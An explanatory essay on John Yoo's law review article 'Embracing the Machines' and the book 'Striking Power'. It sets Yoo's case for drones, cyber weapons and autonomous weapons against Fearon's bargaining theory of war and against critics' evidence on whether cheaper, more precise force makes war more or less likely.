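# John Yoo's "Embracing the Machines": rationalist war and new weapons technologies

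## The article and the bargaining theory of war

"Embracing the Machines: Rationalist War and New Weapons Technologies" is a law review article by John Yoo, a professor of law at the University of California, Berkeley. Yoo argues that states should adopt robots, cyber weapons and other recent military technologies, not restrict them. He bases his argument on the bargaining theory of war, which political scientists developed to explain why wars happen. The theory treats war as a costly failure to reach a deal that both sides would have preferred to fighting. Scholars also call it the rationalist theory of war, hence the phrase "rationalist war" in the title.

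The article is usually cited as volume 105 of the California Law Review (2017). Bookforum's link roundup *War and new weapons technologies* lists Yoo as its only author. Jeremy Rabkin, who is often named alongside Yoo in this connection, co-wrote the 2017 book *Striking Power*, not the article. The mix-up probably comes from the book's earlier title. In an interview about a talk Yoo gave in April 2017, McIntyre called Yoo's upcoming book *Embracing the Machines: Robots, Cyber, and New Rules for War*. Encounter Books published it that September as *Striking Power*, but some catalogues kept the old title. For example, East Carolina University's library record for *Striking Power* lists the online version as Rabkin's *Embracing the machines* (2017), in an entry that doesn't mention Yoo.

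Yoo was a deputy assistant attorney general at the US Justice Department from 2001 to 2003, according to his literary agency, Writers' Representatives. There he wrote what became known as the "torture memos", which KQED's *UC Law Professor John Yoo on Changing the Rules of War* (2017) describes as arguing that waterboarding and other harsh interrogation methods might be legal. He therefore already had a record of reading the legal limits on American conduct in war narrowly when he took up the subject of new weapons. Rabkin is a law professor at George Mason University. He also taught in Cornell University's Department of Government for more than two decades and served on the board of the US Institute of Peace, according to the book's author's note on AbeBooks.

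### Why war is a puzzle

The standard statement of the bargaining theory is the political scientist James Fearon's article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, published in the journal *International Organization* (Fearon 1995). It begins with three possible reasons why wars recur even though they are costly. Leaders may be irrational and neglect the costs. They may enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Or they may weigh the costs properly and fight anyway. Fearon deals only with the third case. He notes that many scholars had given it a special standing, partly because studies of particular wars often concluded that fighting could be a rational choice for the leaders involved.

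Such a war is a puzzle even if each side expected to gain more from fighting than it would lose. Suppose the war ends with one state holding a disputed province. Both states would have been better off agreeing to that outcome beforehand, because they would have avoided the dead soldiers and wrecked cities. This is true even if the losses were small and the winner thinks the province was worth them. Fearon made a similar complaint about the familiar claim that wars happen because no world government exists to stop them. The absence of a world government explains why states are free to fight, but not why two states fail to reach a settlement that would leave both better off.

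A little algebra makes this precise. Suppose states A and B dispute a prize that they can divide, such as a stretch of territory, and count the whole prize as 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount a and costs B an amount b, both as shares of the prize. On average, then, war is worth p − a to A, and A should accept any peaceful share larger than that. War is worth 1 − p − b to B. B should therefore concede any share to A that leaves B with more than 1 − p − b, which means any share for A below p + b. Both sides prefer a deal to a war whenever A's share lies between

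p − a and p + b.

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the combined cost of the war, so there is room for a deal as long as fighting costs anything.

As an illustration, with numbers that are not Yoo's, suppose A and B dispute a prize of 100, A's probability of winning a war is p = 0.6, and each side's costs of fighting are 10. War is then worth an average of 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A will accept any share above 50, and B will agree to any share for A below 70, since that leaves B more than 30. Both therefore prefer any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 to war. Such settlements exist because war leaves the two states with a combined 80, while a settlement leaves them with the full 100.

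The theory doesn't predict where in the range they will settle. A would like 69 and B would like 51, and both would prefer either figure to war. States can therefore agree that war is wasteful and still have 20 points to bargain over, which gives each a reason to bluff.

This argument rests on three assumptions, none of which Fearon thought especially restrictive. First, there is a true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, each state likes getting half the prize for certain at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing, though Fearon allowed that Hitler may have been an exception. Third, the prize can be split finely enough for some division to fall inside the bargaining range.

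The terms a and b measure the cost of war relative to what a state could gain from it, not simply the number of people killed or the money spent. Fearon noted that if two states see little to gain from beating each other, their costs in this sense are large even when neither expects much damage. A war that destroys 10 billion dollars' worth of equipment has a much higher relative cost if the prize is an empty rock than if it is an oil-rich province. A weapon's technical specifications therefore aren't enough to determine a and b, though a weapon that spares soldiers or buildings will normally lower them.

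### How bargaining fails

If a range of acceptable deals always exists, something must stop states from finding one or from trusting that it will be kept. Fearon considered three possible obstacles: private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes.

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. Fearon illustrated the danger with two players dividing 100 dollars, who can each pay 20 dollars to fight for the whole sum. If both know that the odds are even, fighting is worth 30 dollars to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 30. If each is certain of winning, fighting looks worth 80 dollars to both, and no split of 100 dollars can give them each that much.

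A less extreme disagreement can also rule out a deal. In the example with costs of 10, suppose that A puts its chance of winning at 0.6, while B thinks A's chance is only 0.3. A insists on at least 50, but B will concede no more than 30 + 10 = 40, so there is no bargaining range, although both sides know that war is costly. In general, a deal is possible only while the gap between the two estimates is smaller than the combined costs, a + b. Here the gap is 0.3 and the costs total 0.2.

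Fearon's explanation of why rival states don't simply share what they know is central to this part of the theory. A state that expects a better deal if it looks strong has an incentive to exaggerate, and its opponent knows this and discounts what it hears. A state can also have reason to hide its strength, since revealing a surprise weapon gives its enemy time to prepare. Talk alone therefore settles little. A costly signal can do better because it is an act that a state without resolve would not take. The classic example is moving an army to the border. But such signals can themselves carry a risk of war, and a state will sometimes mistake a real threat for a bluff and challenge it.

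Fearon excluded some kinds of disagreement from his theory. He followed the game theorist John Harsanyi in holding that two fully rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same odds. If military analysts in two countries have the same facts but reach different conclusions about how a technology will perform, because battle is too complicated to work out, Fearon counted this as a failure of reasoning rather than private information. He thought such disagreement entirely plausible but outside his subject. New weapons make that exclusion more awkward, because when a weapon has seldom seen combat, both sides may be guessing, and sharing information honestly would not necessarily bring their guesses together.

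A commitment problem arises when a deal fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it later. It can occur without private information. In the example of the prize of 100, suppose everyone knows that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 within a few years, with costs unchanged. Today, war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both would prefer a permanent split of 65 for A and 35 for B. But once A has grown stronger, war will be worth 80 to A, so A will demand at least that much. B can foresee that it will then get 20 or less, compared with the 30 it can expect from fighting now. If the period after the shift is long enough, B may attack at once, even if A offers it the entire prize until then.

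Political scientists call this preventive war. Fearon argued that A's growth does not cause the war by itself. If some authority could hold A to the 65–35 split, B would have no reason to attack. He put pre-emptive war, in which a state strikes because it expects to be struck, in the same category, along with some wars over strategic territory. Conceding such territory is dangerous because it would strengthen the other side in the next dispute.

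Fearon considers indivisible stakes the weakest of the three explanations. Some prizes seem impossible to divide, such as the Spanish throne, which was the subject of the immediate quarrel before the Franco-Prussian War. In the running example, A expects 50 from war and B expects 30, so giving everything to one side falls outside the range because the other gets 0. But states can usually add money or concessions on other matters, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. They could also draw lots, and Fearon mentioned Mafia families that avoided internal wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts.

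A lottery that gives A the prize with probability 0.6 would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so both would prefer it to war. But the loser could reject the result and fight. This is a commitment problem, and Powell (2006) argued that indivisible stakes in general should be treated as one rather than as a separate explanation for war. That seems right, and it leaves two basic ways for bargaining between rational states to fail. Either they can't find out what deal the other would accept, or they can't rely on the other to keep it.

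The model has a large omission because it treats each state as a single decision-maker that bears the burden of its own wars. Fearon set aside leaders who gain from a war while others bear the burden, although he considered such cases very important in practice. Anyone who uses the theory to recommend weapons that keep a state's own soldiers out of danger has to account for these cases, because such weapons change who bears the burden of a war as well as how large it is.

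### The weapons and the two bodies of law

The term "military robots" covers two quite different machines, remotely piloted drones and autonomous weapons. A remotely piloted drone is an uncrewed armed aircraft whose human operator may be thousands of miles away but still picks the target and decides to shoot. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, takes this definition from a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' investigator on unlawful killings. The US Defense Department uses a similar definition, which includes weapons that a human supervises and can override.

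The two categories overlap in practice because the same machine may have several modes. Navies have long used the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. Heller also cites Russia's Lancet drone, which can circle a set area and then attack a preselected target without human help. He adds that operators normally supervise it, and that as of 2023 it was unclear whether anyone had used it fully autonomously.

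Cyber weapons have no equally settled definition, but they are roughly software that disrupts or damages an opponent's computers or the machinery those computers run. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malicious software that came to light in 2010 after wrecking centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It broke physical equipment without an explosion. Effects of this kind make cyber weapons interesting to Yoo and hard for lawyers to classify. According to Lawfare's review of the book, *Striking Power* also covers space weapons.

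Two bodies of international law apply to all of these weapons. The law on resort to force (*jus ad bellum*) governs when a state may use force at all. Its main source is the UN Charter, which forbids force between states except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Fiveson (2020) notes in *Disruptive Technology and the Future of International Law* that a state's right to use force in self-defence depends on an "armed attack". Whether shooting down an empty drone or sabotaging a power station by computer counts as one is a question under this body of law.

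The law of war (*jus in bello*, or international humanitarian law) governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight. Its most relevant rule here is distinction, which requires them to aim attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The law of war binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. A state that defends itself lawfully still breaks the law of war if it bombs a school that has no military use, and an aggressor can in principle obey every rule about targets.

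Much of the argument over new weapons confuses the law of war with the question of whether states resort to force. The complaint that a robot can't tell a soldier from a farmer concerns the law of war, while the complaint that robots will make governments more willing to start wars concerns the resort to force and can't be answered with better sensors. Heller deals with the two separately for this reason. The bargaining theory bears most directly on the second complaint because it tries to explain why states start fighting when they could have settled. It is much less relevant to whom they may shoot at once they have begun.

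## Yoo's case for new weapons and its relation to "Striking Power"

Critics usually object that armed drones make force too easy to use. Philip Alston, a human rights expert for the United Nations, complained that "they make it easier to kill without risk to a State's forces". Heyns warned that the first states to use drones widely could set precedents that weaken the protection of life elsewhere. Yoo's answer relies on the bargaining theory. If states often fight because they misjudge each other, a weapon that helps them judge better might prevent some wars even though it makes force easier to use.

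The article's title refers to this theory, but the steps below come from the preface and first chapter of Rabkin and Yoo's book, *Striking Power*, where they make the case without naming the theory or using algebra. The links to the theory and the numerical examples are therefore a reconstruction, meant to show the argument at its strongest.

### The argument step by step

The case for new weapons begins with casualties. In *Striking Power*, Rabkin and Yoo contrast precise weapons with the mass armies of the twentieth century, which industry equipped with cheap, highly lethal arms. At the Somme in 1916, the two sides suffered more than a million killed and wounded in under five months. About 30 million civilians died in the Second World War. They argue that a drone can hit an arms factory that an air force would once have attacked with waves of bombers, and that a cyber attack can disable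 an enemy's systems without physically destroying anything.

This claim is about how states fight wars, and it doesn't by itself imply that wars will become rarer. In the bargaining theory, lowering the costs of war narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. Rabkin and Yoo therefore base their argument that new weapons prevent wars on information.

*Striking Power* attributes many wars to miscalculation. In its account, Saddam Hussein seems to have seized Kuwait because he assumed nobody would seriously oppose him. The book argues that robots and cyber weapons could reduce such errors by giving states new ways to signal their resolve.

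They say little in these pages about how the signals would work, but the theory suggests an answer. A weak state can bluff with words, but it can't fake destroying a well-guarded radar station. If a drone destroys one, the opponent learns that the attacker could find the station and get past its defences. The attacker can then pause to see whether the opponent gives way, and choose a harder target if it doesn't. A state that can only make speeches or invade can't reveal its strength gradually.

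The next step in the argument is that better information makes settlement easier. In the earlier example, A insisted on at least 50 of the 100, while B would concede no more than 40 because it put A's chance of winning at 0.3. If a successful strike persuades B to raise that estimate to 0.5, B will concede up to 60, and both sides will prefer any settlement that gives A between 50 and 60 over war.

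A failed strike could also help. If A's drones never reach the radar station, A may cut its own estimate to 0.4. It will then accept anything above 30, and B was already willing to concede up to 40. A strike can help whichever side turns out to be wrong, as long as it brings the two estimates closer and does little harm, since an opponent that wants revenge may become less willing to settle.

Kuwait suits this account well because Saddam allegedly misjudged other states' resolve. Rabkin and Yoo's other example is Israel's attack on its Arab neighbours in 1967, which they attribute partly to a lack of trust in potential allies. They suggest that new weapons could also signal trustworthiness. This argument seems weaker to me than the one about Kuwait.

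Doubt about what an ally will do later is closer to a commitment problem than to a problem of private information, and a display of force today does little to constrain what anyone does next year. Pre-emptive wars can also arise from the advantage of striking first, which better signals do not remove.

Information could also matter once a war has begun. The Center for Global Security Research (2018), part of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, listed clearer communication "between nations at war" among the benefits of the new weapons in its notice for a talk on the book. This claim is more modest than the claim that the weapons prevent war, since it is only that the two sides might stop fighting sooner.

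Rabkin and Yoo write in the preface to *Striking Power* that western governments rely on economic sanctions because they are reluctant to use force, and that sanctions punish entire populations. Drones and cyber attacks could damage the target state's economy more selectively, and would work faster, giving the target less time to adapt. Rabkin and Yoo recommend them especially where a large military response would be excessive but words are not enough.

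The bargaining theory can explain why a state would value such an option. Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war over a prize worth 100, but can fight only by invading, at a cost of 70. War is worth 60 − 70 = −10 to A, which is worse than getting nothing. B knows this and can refuse to concede anything. If new weapons let A fight for the same prize at a cost of 10, war is worth 50 to A, and B has to take A's demands seriously.

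This change helps A a lot, but it may not make peace more likely. Before it, A would not have used force, however unfair it found the outcome. Now B must either concede or risk a fight. Rabkin and Yoo accept this consequence. They expect that nations "may turn to force more often to promote desirable ends", such as stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction and preventing human rights catastrophes. They hope to reduce full-scale hostilities, so by that measure a world with many more drone strikes and somewhat fewer invasions would be a success.

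Rabkin and Yoo conclude that early restrictions would forfeit these gains and could even make conflict more brutal. Whether that is right depends on what a government would do without the new weapons. A ban on drones leads to more deaths if the government sends bombers instead, but it may save lives if the government would otherwise do nothing. Rabkin and Yoo also think that early bans usually fail. This is in tension with their fear that bans will do harm, because a ban that everyone ignores forfeits nothing. The two claims are compatible if some states obey a ban and others cheat, and Rabkin and Yoo do warn that states that honour old rules will be at a disadvantage against those that don't.

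### Where autonomy comes in

Very little of this argument requires artificial intelligence. A remotely piloted drone can destroy the radar station, and a cyber attack can disrupt the bank. Signalling arguably works better with a human in charge, because a strike reveals a government's resolve only if the opponent believes the government chose it. If an autonomous weapon picks the target, the opponent may wonder whether the strike was a signal or a malfunction.

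Autonomy matters mainly to the claim about casualties. In *Killer Robots Will Save Human Lives* (2017), an essay adapted from the book, Rabkin and Yoo argue that machines may make fewer targeting errors than human soldiers, and that taking people out of the firing decision "could elevate the humanity of combat". They also point out that armies already use weapons that strike without a direct human decision, such as land mines, which explode when someone comes near, and cruise missiles, which follow a programmed flight path.

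The land mine shows that such weapons are not new, but it is an odd example for a humanitarian argument because a mine can't tell a soldier from a child. The cruise missile is a better precedent for precision, but it is a weaker precedent for autonomy than the mine because people normally choose its target before launch, while the disputed weapons would select their own.

The evidence in "Embracing the Machines" that machines might outperform people comes from driving. The essay reports that Google's self-driving cars had covered more than half a million miles without an accident, while Americans drove about 3 trillion miles a year, with 32,000 deaths. That is roughly one death for every 94 million miles, so a car exactly as deadly as the average human driver would almost certainly have covered half a million miles without killing anyone. Having no accidents is more impressive than having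 no deaths, but the essay gives no human accident rate for comparison. Weapons would also face enemies with every reason to deceive them, whereas other road users rarely try to trick a car.

Rabkin and Yoo don't claim to have settled the matter. They ask governments to weigh improvements in accuracy against the risk that robots will "run amok" before ruling out research. This is a reasonable argument for testing autonomous weapons but a weaker one for deploying them, and it doesn't depend on the bargaining theory.

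### From "A Return to Coercion" to "Striking Power"

Rabkin and Yoo (2014) set out the legal side of the project before the article, in *A Return to Coercion*. They discussed American threats to bomb Syria and Iran, which aimed to stop both countries from developing weapons of mass destruction. They saw these threats as a return to an older idea that international law lets states use force as punishment. They acknowledged that most academic specialists read the UN Charter as allowing force only in immediate self-defence, but they wanted to widen both the reasons a state may use force and the targets it may attack, including some civilian property.

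In the paper's abstract, new weapons support this legal argument. According to the abstract, drone strikes and cyber attacks can focus on carefully chosen civilian targets, and so can "help resolve disputes between nations with less overall destruction". The abstract mentions neither autonomous weapons nor the bargaining theory. But to describe attacks as resolving disputes is already to treat force as a way of reaching a settlement, and the theory could later give a reason to expect this to work.

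*Striking Power* keeps the 2014 paper's theme, and its second chapter, "Returning to Coercion", nearly repeats the paper's title. Until a few months before publication, the book was also going to have the main title "Embracing the Machines". The article's subtitle refers to a theory of war, but the book was published with a subtitle about rules, "How Cyber, Robots, and Space Weapons Change the Rules for War".

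The table of contents of *Striking Power* has the same emphasis. The first two of its seven chapters survey war, weapons and the rules of warfare. The next two cover the history of the law of war, one of them titled "How the Law of War Was Hijacked". The last three cover robots, cyber weapons and space weapons, with a chapter on each. In the first chapter, Rabkin and Yoo state their programme, which is for the law to allow wider use of new weapons and more frequent use of force.

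The bargaining argument applies only partly to space weapons. Satellites supply the sensors and communications that make precise strikes possible, so the argument about drones extends to them. But Rabkin and Yoo also hope that future orbital weapons could provide a workable defence against nuclear missiles. Such a defence would change the balance of power as well as reveal a state's strength, and a rival that saw it coming might have a motive to attack before the defence was ready. This is the commitment problem behind preventive war, and better information about the system could make that problem worse.

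Besides the bargaining theory, the book's case relies on the economic idea of a public good, which Rabkin and Yoo use in the preface. International stability benefits every country, whether or not that country helps pay for it, so each has an incentive to leave the work to others. As a result, countries do too little to oppose aggressors and terrorists. If force becomes cheaper and more effective, more governments may be willing to act.

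This argument has a different aim from the one about signals. The bargaining theory treats fighting as a failure, and new weapons help if they let states settle without it, whereas the public-good argument holds that the world suffers from too little force and that new weapons help by increasing the supply. Both can be true, for instance if frequent small strikes deter large wars. But a reader could accept Fearon's theory and still reject the preface's view that governments intervene too seldom, or could favor more intervention without relying on Fearon's theory.

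### The charge that robots encourage war

In *Killer Robots Will Save Human Lives*, Rabkin and Yoo challenge two critics. Lawrence Korb, a security analyst, feared that robots would make leaders think war was easy and that they could win one with "three men and a satellite phone". P. W. Singer of the Brookings Institution predicted that "we'll become more likely to use force" as uncrewed systems spread.

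Rabkin and Yoo reply in the essay that remote operation does not set drones apart, because artillery, bombers and ballistic missiles also kill from a distance. For them, the important question is whether drones can hit enemy targets while reducing the overall harm to soldiers and civilians. If robots improve accuracy and lower casualties, they argue, the humanitarian aims of the law of war are a reason to encourage their use.

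Korb and Singer's complaint was about how often governments would use force, but Rabkin and Yoo's reply is about how much harm each use does. Total harm depends on both. If drones halve the deaths per operation but lead a government to launch three times as many operations, deaths rise by half. To show that robots save lives overall, Rabkin and Yoo would need to estimate the increase in operations, which they don't do in the essay.

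Rabkin and Yoo's best evidence on harm comes from Pakistan. By the estimates they cite, American drone strikes there killed 2,789 members of the Taliban, al-Qaeda and their allies between 2006 and 2015, along with 158 civilians, who made up about 5% of the dead. They compare this with the thousands of bombs that air forces would have dropped in the Second World War or Vietnam to eliminate similar targets. The comparison is too favorable to drones if the realistic alternative in Pakistan was a commando raid or no attack at all.

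The same estimates give some support to Singer. The United States launched 389 strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015, only eleven of them before January 2008. The availability of drones can't be the whole explanation, since the war in neighbouring Afghanistan and two presidents' decisions also affected the number. But Yoo gives reasons to expect drone use to grow, and they are the same features that worried Korb. He points out that the US Air Force could buy twenty Predator drones for the price of one F-35 fighter, operate them at a far lower hourly cost and keep them over a target for much longer, without risking a pilot.

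Yoo returned to the subject in April 2024 with "A Legal Framework for the Use of Drones in War", written for *Strategika 91*, an issue on the war in Ukraine. A Hoover Institution essay that is probably the same piece is more cautious about the technology than the 2017 book. It describes the benefits of the new weapons as "evolutionary—not revolutionary" and notes that trenches, massed artillery and attrition had produced a stalemate in Ukraine despite the many drones in use.

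In the Hoover essay, though, Yoo more directly addresses whether new weapons will make war more frequent. He recognises that a defence based on precision doesn't answer the critics' main worry, which is that cheap and accurate strikes will lower the threshold for war. He replies that defenders of international order are currently too hesitant to act, partly because of the casualties from ground combat. He therefore welcomes technologies that make intervention more precise and less costly. He largely accepts Singer's prediction but disputes that the result would be bad.

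## Whether cheaper and more precise force makes war less likely

Suppose again that A and B dispute a prize of 100, that A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, and that fighting costs each side 10. A insists on at least 60 - 10 = 50. This time B puts A's chance at only 0.45, so B will concede up to 45 + 10 = 55. Any share for A between 50 and 55 still avoids a war.

If drones cut A's cost of fighting to 2, war is worth 58 to A. A therefore demands at least 58, but B still won't offer more than 55. A deal is no longer possible, even though B's information and the value A places on the prize haven't changed. A's higher cost of fighting had left room for a deal despite B's mistake.

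Yoo in effect answers that A can use its drones to correct the mistake. If a limited strike convinces B that A's chance really is 0.6, B will concede up to 70, and a bargaining range opens from 58 to 70. Even a less convincing strike can be enough, because some deal exists once B raises its estimate above 0.48. But if B also gets cheap drones and its own cost of fighting falls to 2, its estimate has to rise above 0.56, because a deal then requires the two sides' estimates to differ by less than four percentage points.

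Cheap weapons therefore mean that a smaller disagreement can lead to war, but limited strikes may also narrow the disagreement. Which effect is larger depends on how much an opponent learns from a cheap strike, and the algebra doesn't determine that.

### What a cheap strike reveals

The example favours Yoo's argument because B is mistaken about A's strength, and a drone that gets past air defences is decent evidence of strength. Often, though, the doubt is about resolve. Gartzke (2019) argues in *Blood and robots* that a battle between machines shows which side has the better machines but reveals little about how much either side cares, unless the machines are expensive relative to the stakes. A government that risks only equipment may be determined, or it may have joined the fight because it had little to lose.

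The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain used this point to explain American failures in her book *Cheap Threats* (2016). Sechser reviews her argument in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*. Since late in the Cold War, the United States has made force cheaper for itself with a volunteer army, contractors, precision air power, drones and borrowed money, which in her view has made its threats less convincing. She found that American threats meant to change an opponent's behaviour succeeded 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% afterwards.

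Those percentages come from only 19 cases, eleven during the Cold War and eight after it, and Sechser disputes three of the early successes. There is no evidence that a rumoured American nuclear ultimatum of 1953 ever reached China. In 1970, mechanical breakdowns and Jordanian resistance, not the American fleet, stopped Syria's tanks. The terms North Vietnam signed after the bombing of 1972 were virtually identical to ones it had accepted three months earlier. Without these three successes, the Cold War success rate falls to 27%. That removes most of Chamberlain's statistical support for her theory, though it doesn't refute the theory, because there are so few cases.

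Sechser also objects, more basically, that if force really were cheap for the United States, no one would doubt that it would use it. Chamberlain answers that opponents such as Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi expected some bombing but doubted that the Americans would stay. Sechser thinks this shows that war was "not cheap enough", because bombing was cheap but the long ground campaign needed to impose American terms was not. President Obama had publicly ruled out ground troops in Libya, so on this account Gaddafi judged American resolve correctly.

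This supports Yoo's argument in principle, because a cheap threat isn't necessarily empty. It offers less support for the weapons he recommends. A government that fights only with drones may be signaling that it won't risk soldiers. After a successful strike, B could then decide that A is more accurate than it had thought but less likely to keep fighting, and might not raise its estimate of A's chance of winning.

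The best evidence for Yoo's view comes from Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford. Zegart (2014) suggested that cheap signals from drones might coerce opponents more effectively than troops on the ground. She later argued that long wars test whether a state can keep fighting, and that a threat to keep striking for years is easier to believe if each year costs little. She tested the idea on 259 experienced foreign military officers attending the National Defense University and the Naval War College in the United States between 2015 and 2017. According to Stanford University's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she concluded that high-cost threats may be less credible than theorists had assumed, and that drones may signal resolve better because a state can keep using them.

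The officers are a better sample for this purpose than students or the general public, but they were giving opinions, not deciding whether to surrender territory. Zegart was also asking specifically about the next generation of drones, essentially uncrewed fighter jets, and her conclusion applies to states that have armed drones facing states that don't. That situation may be getting rarer. By late 2025, about 100 countries had access to military drones of some kind, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*.

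Even a believable threat may fail if the target doubts that obeying will end the strikes. The Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021) quotes an article on counterterrorism in which Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto conclude that armed drones do real harm to terrorists but make it harder to give clear threats and assurances of restraint. This is a commitment problem. If A can watch B constantly and strike at almost no risk, B has little reason to trust A's promise to stop, and better information about A's strength won't change that.

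Cyber weapons fit Yoo's account of signalling least well. A state that reveals a cyber weapon shows its opponent which weakness to repair, so it has a strong reason to hide the weapon until it needs it. Duck of Minerva's *Not What We Bargained For* (2015) raises a more general problem. Bargaining models start with one state making a public demand of another, but cyber attacks usually arrive without a demand, and often without a known sender. The target can hardly revise its view of an attacker it can't identify, or offer a concession that nobody has asked for. An attacker could solve this by claiming responsibility and stating its terms, but it would then lose the secrecy that makes cyber attacks attractive.

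### Unequal rivals and equal ones

Some of this disagreement disappears if we separate threats between rivals of very unequal power from threats between rivals that can badly hurt each other, as *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) does. The paper is about autonomous weapons, but much of its evidence comes from remotely piloted drones, such as the 568 American strikes between 2002 and 2015 in which no pilot died. Its reasoning applies to both technologies because it depends on how much a state loses by fighting, not on whether a human selects the target.

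Cheaper weapons can let a strong state carry out a threat that would otherwise be a bluff, as in the earlier example of a state that could otherwise fight only by invading. Sterbenz and Trager therefore agree with Zegart that such a state can be believed without an expensive signal. But they expect more disputes, because the state will also have reason to make threats over minor issues it would once have ignored. They also expect strong states to rely more on their reputations. Private diplomacy often persuades because making a demand is risky, and a state much stronger than its opponent risks little by making one. Once reputation is at stake, both sides have an extra reason not to back down.

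Drones change less between equals. Most of the losses in such a war come from the damage the enemy can do to each side's cities, and A's drones don't stop B's missiles. The combined losses stay high, which preserves the bargaining range, but sending a few cheap machines to the border doesn't show that A is willing to accept those losses. Sterbenz and Trager think states will still need signals that put people in danger, such as tripwire forces, small contingents whose deaths would pull their country into the war.

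Signals sent with cheaper force work best when a strong state is bullying a weak one, where they also encourage more bullying. They work worst between major powers, whose wars kill the most people. This is a problem for Yoo's argument because Rabkin and Yoo hope above all to reduce full-scale hostilities, and so most need the signals to work between major powers. Sterbenz and Trager also warn that fast autonomous weapons could make a disabling first strike more attractive, which would worsen the commitment problem behind pre-emptive war.

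The new weapons may also be changing which rivals count as equal. *Striking Power* mostly considers how western governments could use them against weaker opponents. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) describes militaries using cheap AI-enabled machines, often built from commercial parts, to destroy tanks, air defences and ships that cost vastly more. If weak states can do this to strong ones, strong states again have more to lose from war. That could make them more cautious, but it would also make weak states readier to resist.

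Gartzke is more pessimistic about unequal wars. He expects the weaker side to avoid the robots, since destroying them achieves little, and to look for people to hurt elsewhere. He cites Somalia, where the deaths of 18 Americans in Mogadishu persuaded President Clinton to withdraw. A side that can't reach enemy soldiers must attack civilians or lose. Even in a war between two robot armies, the loser can refuse to concede and build more robots. Gartzke therefore predicts more frequent but less decisive fighting, with more civilians among the targets.

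Gartzke accepts that automation could prevent some wars, because opponents should give way without a fight where everyone can see that the side with robots would win. Automation may therefore move wars from some places to others as well as adding to them. But opponents are likely to give way only if they agree about who would win. Yoo hopes drone strikes will produce that agreement, while Gartzke thinks they often won't.

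### Heller on the threshold for war

Heller defends autonomous weapons against most of their critics, but he thinks the most persuasive objection is that they will make wars easier to start. He calls this objection "almost certainly descriptively correct". Voters in democracies turn against wars when their own soldiers die, but losing machines doesn't upset them.

Heller thinks critics have understated the problem. He cites experiments by Robert Johns and Graeme Davies in two Western countries, in which support for military action fell as foreign civilian deaths rose, even when the civilians belonged to a different religious group. By killing fewer civilians, a more precise weapon thus removes a second restraint on governments. Rabkin and Yoo present precision as the humane answer to the critics, but Heller's evidence suggests it is one reason the critics are right about the lower threshold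 for war.

Nevertheless, Heller doubts that this justifies a ban. A ban would work by keeping soldiers in danger so that their leaders hesitate to go to war. If the leaders go to war anyway, soldiers die even though the ban failed to prevent the war. A ban would also cover states defending themselves, and Heller asks why Ukraine should have to risk its soldiers where machines could fight. This is a strong point about self-defence, but it is incomplete as a general argument, because a ban that prevents a war spares soldiers and civilians on both sides. Whether a ban is justified depends on how many wars it would prevent, which Heller doesn't estimate.

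He also replies that the objection would apply to high-altitude bombing, guided rockets and even sniper rifles, since they too protect the people who use them. Anyone who wants to restrain governments by keeping war dangerous for their own troops would have to oppose most of the weapons of the past century, and Heller sees no prospect of states giving them up. Rabkin and Yoo make a similar prediction in their book *Striking Power*, replying to Alston that states with advanced weapons will see no virtue in risking more of their troops instead.

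They are probably right about what states will do. But an objection to robots can be valid even if it also applies to bombers, and a government could reasonably decide that bombers are here to stay while autonomous weapons are still new enough to limit. Heller ends by calling it a tragedy that the more humane war becomes, the harder it will be to abolish.

Yoo's evidence is also limited to democracies. A dictator who can hide or ignore casualties has less to fear from them, so replacing soldiers with machines may change his decisions less.

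### Drones in recent crises and wars

The most direct experimental evidence concerns what happens after someone shoots down a drone. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams. Each team played American military planners in a crisis between two invented countries, one of them a US ally. The other country had just shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft with a missile. For four teams, the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and for three it was a plane whose four crew members died. The teams had 30 minutes to propose a response.

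All three teams that lost a crewed plane recommended military strikes. None of the four that lost a drone did, preferring measures such as diplomatic protests, flights further from the border, or fighter escorts for future drones. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, a random division would produce this split only once in 35 times. The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, but seven teams playing one scenario can't show how often real governments would behave this way.

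Some real incidents look similar. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million, and the United States responded with a cyber attack instead of an air strike. President Trump said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board.

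These findings support a claim close to Yoo's but not the same as his. Lin-Greenberg tested how people react to losing a drone, but the signalling argument depends on how a government reacts when a drone hits it, and whether it then offers better terms. People may react mildly to losing their own drone and still be furious when a drone kills their colleagues.

In his 2025 book *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg goes somewhat further. He argues that drone attacks are less of an affront to the target's honour than other attacks, and that drones help states gather intelligence that can head off dangerous confrontations. The point about intelligence supports the bargaining theory, since drones can reduce private information. But they do this by watching the other side, which a surveillance drone can do without attacking anything. A state could welcome such drones while rejecting nearly everything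 else in Yoo's programme.

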